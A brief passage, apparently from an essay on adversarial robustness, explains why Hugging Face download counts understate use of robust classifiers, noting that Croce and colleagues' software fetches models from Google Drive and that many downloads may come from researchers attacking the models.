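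It's hard to compare how often people download robust and ordinary classifiers. Croce and colleagues' software fetches its models from Google Drive, so Hugging Face's counts omit those downloads and understate the use of robust models. Many downloads of robust models may also come from researchers who want to attack them, so even a complete count wouldn't show how many websites use one.
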